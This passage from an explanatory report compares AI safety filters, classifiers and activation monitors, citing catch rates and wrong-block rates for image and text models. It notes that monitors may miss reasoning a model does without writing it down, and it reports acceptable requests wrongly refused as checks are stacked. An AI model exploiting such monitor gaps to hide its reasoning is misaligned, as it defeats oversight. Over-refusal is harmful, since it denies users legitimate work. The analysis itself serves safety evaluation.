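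Anthropic also has monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text. These have a broader purpose, as they look for misconduct by the model as well as misuse by its users. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that checks only their written output may miss more. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic runs these monitors in production, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

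That caution applies less to the probe, which answers one question and which testers have attacked for many hours. Monitoring for any kind of misconduct is much harder, and developers may have few confirmed cases to test such a monitor on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

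### Delay, cost and control

An image filter can act only after the system has made the picture, so when it blocks one, the provider has paid for a picture nobody sees and the user has waited for nothing. A prompt filter avoids both problems, which is a good reason to run one first, as OpenAI does. A provider can show text as the model writes it, but a user may then read a harmful opening before the classifier flags it. Holding the answer back until it is complete would prevent that but make every user wait.

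The extra computation is no longer a strong objection to checking text output. If Anthropic's older design needed about as much computing power in the 2026 tests as in the 2025 paper, the final version would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. OpenAI's system cards for Sora 2 and its recent image models don't include comparable figures.

An output filter, like a prompt filter, gives little protection when users run the model themselves. They can do this with the video models in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, which NVIDIA published under a permissive licence.

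Some rules also depend on facts that a picture can't show, such as whether the person in it agreed to appear. OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a block on videos of real people, except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo. The filter could then check a record of consent instead of inferring it from the video.

### Several checks together

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has the best measurement of a prompt filter and an output filter on the same requests. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to produce forbidden images, used an automated grader to pick out the images that broke the rules, and checked which of those each filter would have stopped. It did this for the model's standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

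| Mode | Forbidden images | Prompt check caught | Image check caught | Either caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| Thinking | 464 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% |

In standard mode, the image check caught 129 forbidden images that the prompt check missed, and the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed. In thinking mode, the numbers were 184 and 49. The image check was therefore more valuable. But removing the prompt check would have let through more than three times as many forbidden images in standard mode (87 instead of 27) and nearly twice as many in thinking mode (107 instead of 58).

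The two checks' mistakes were also almost independent. In standard mode, 3.9% of the forbidden images got past both checks, and in thinking mode 12.5% did. Full independence would predict 2.9% and 12.0%. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, however, four filters together let through several times what independence would predict. OpenAI's results may make the checks look somewhat better than they are, because an automated grader could overlook the same images as an automated filter.

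Thinking mode's lower catch rates don't mean it was less safe, because in both modes a little under 1% of all images were forbidden and got past both checks. Thinking mode turned most of the troublesome requests into acceptable pictures, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% in standard mode. The ones that did were probably harder to recognise.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar benefit for text. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the prompt classifier lowered that to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The team added the answer classifier last, so these results don't show how well it would have worked without the prompt classifier.

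When any one check can block a request, each additional check also adds wrong blocks. OpenAI measured this for the image generator in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), using conversations from outside testers who had tried to get round its safeguards. With prompt and output blocking, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and refused 5.9% of the acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse requests too, the first figure rose 1.6 points to 97.1% and the second rose 8.5 points to 14.4%, as prediction 2 would lead one to expect. Ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals than these testers did. The later card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a 96.1% catch rate but no figure for wrong blocks.

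Anthropic's two-stage design partly avoids this problem because the first check can't refuse anything by itself. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which refused about one in a hundred of those exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either one alone. However, the second stage never examines an attack that the probe doesn't flag.
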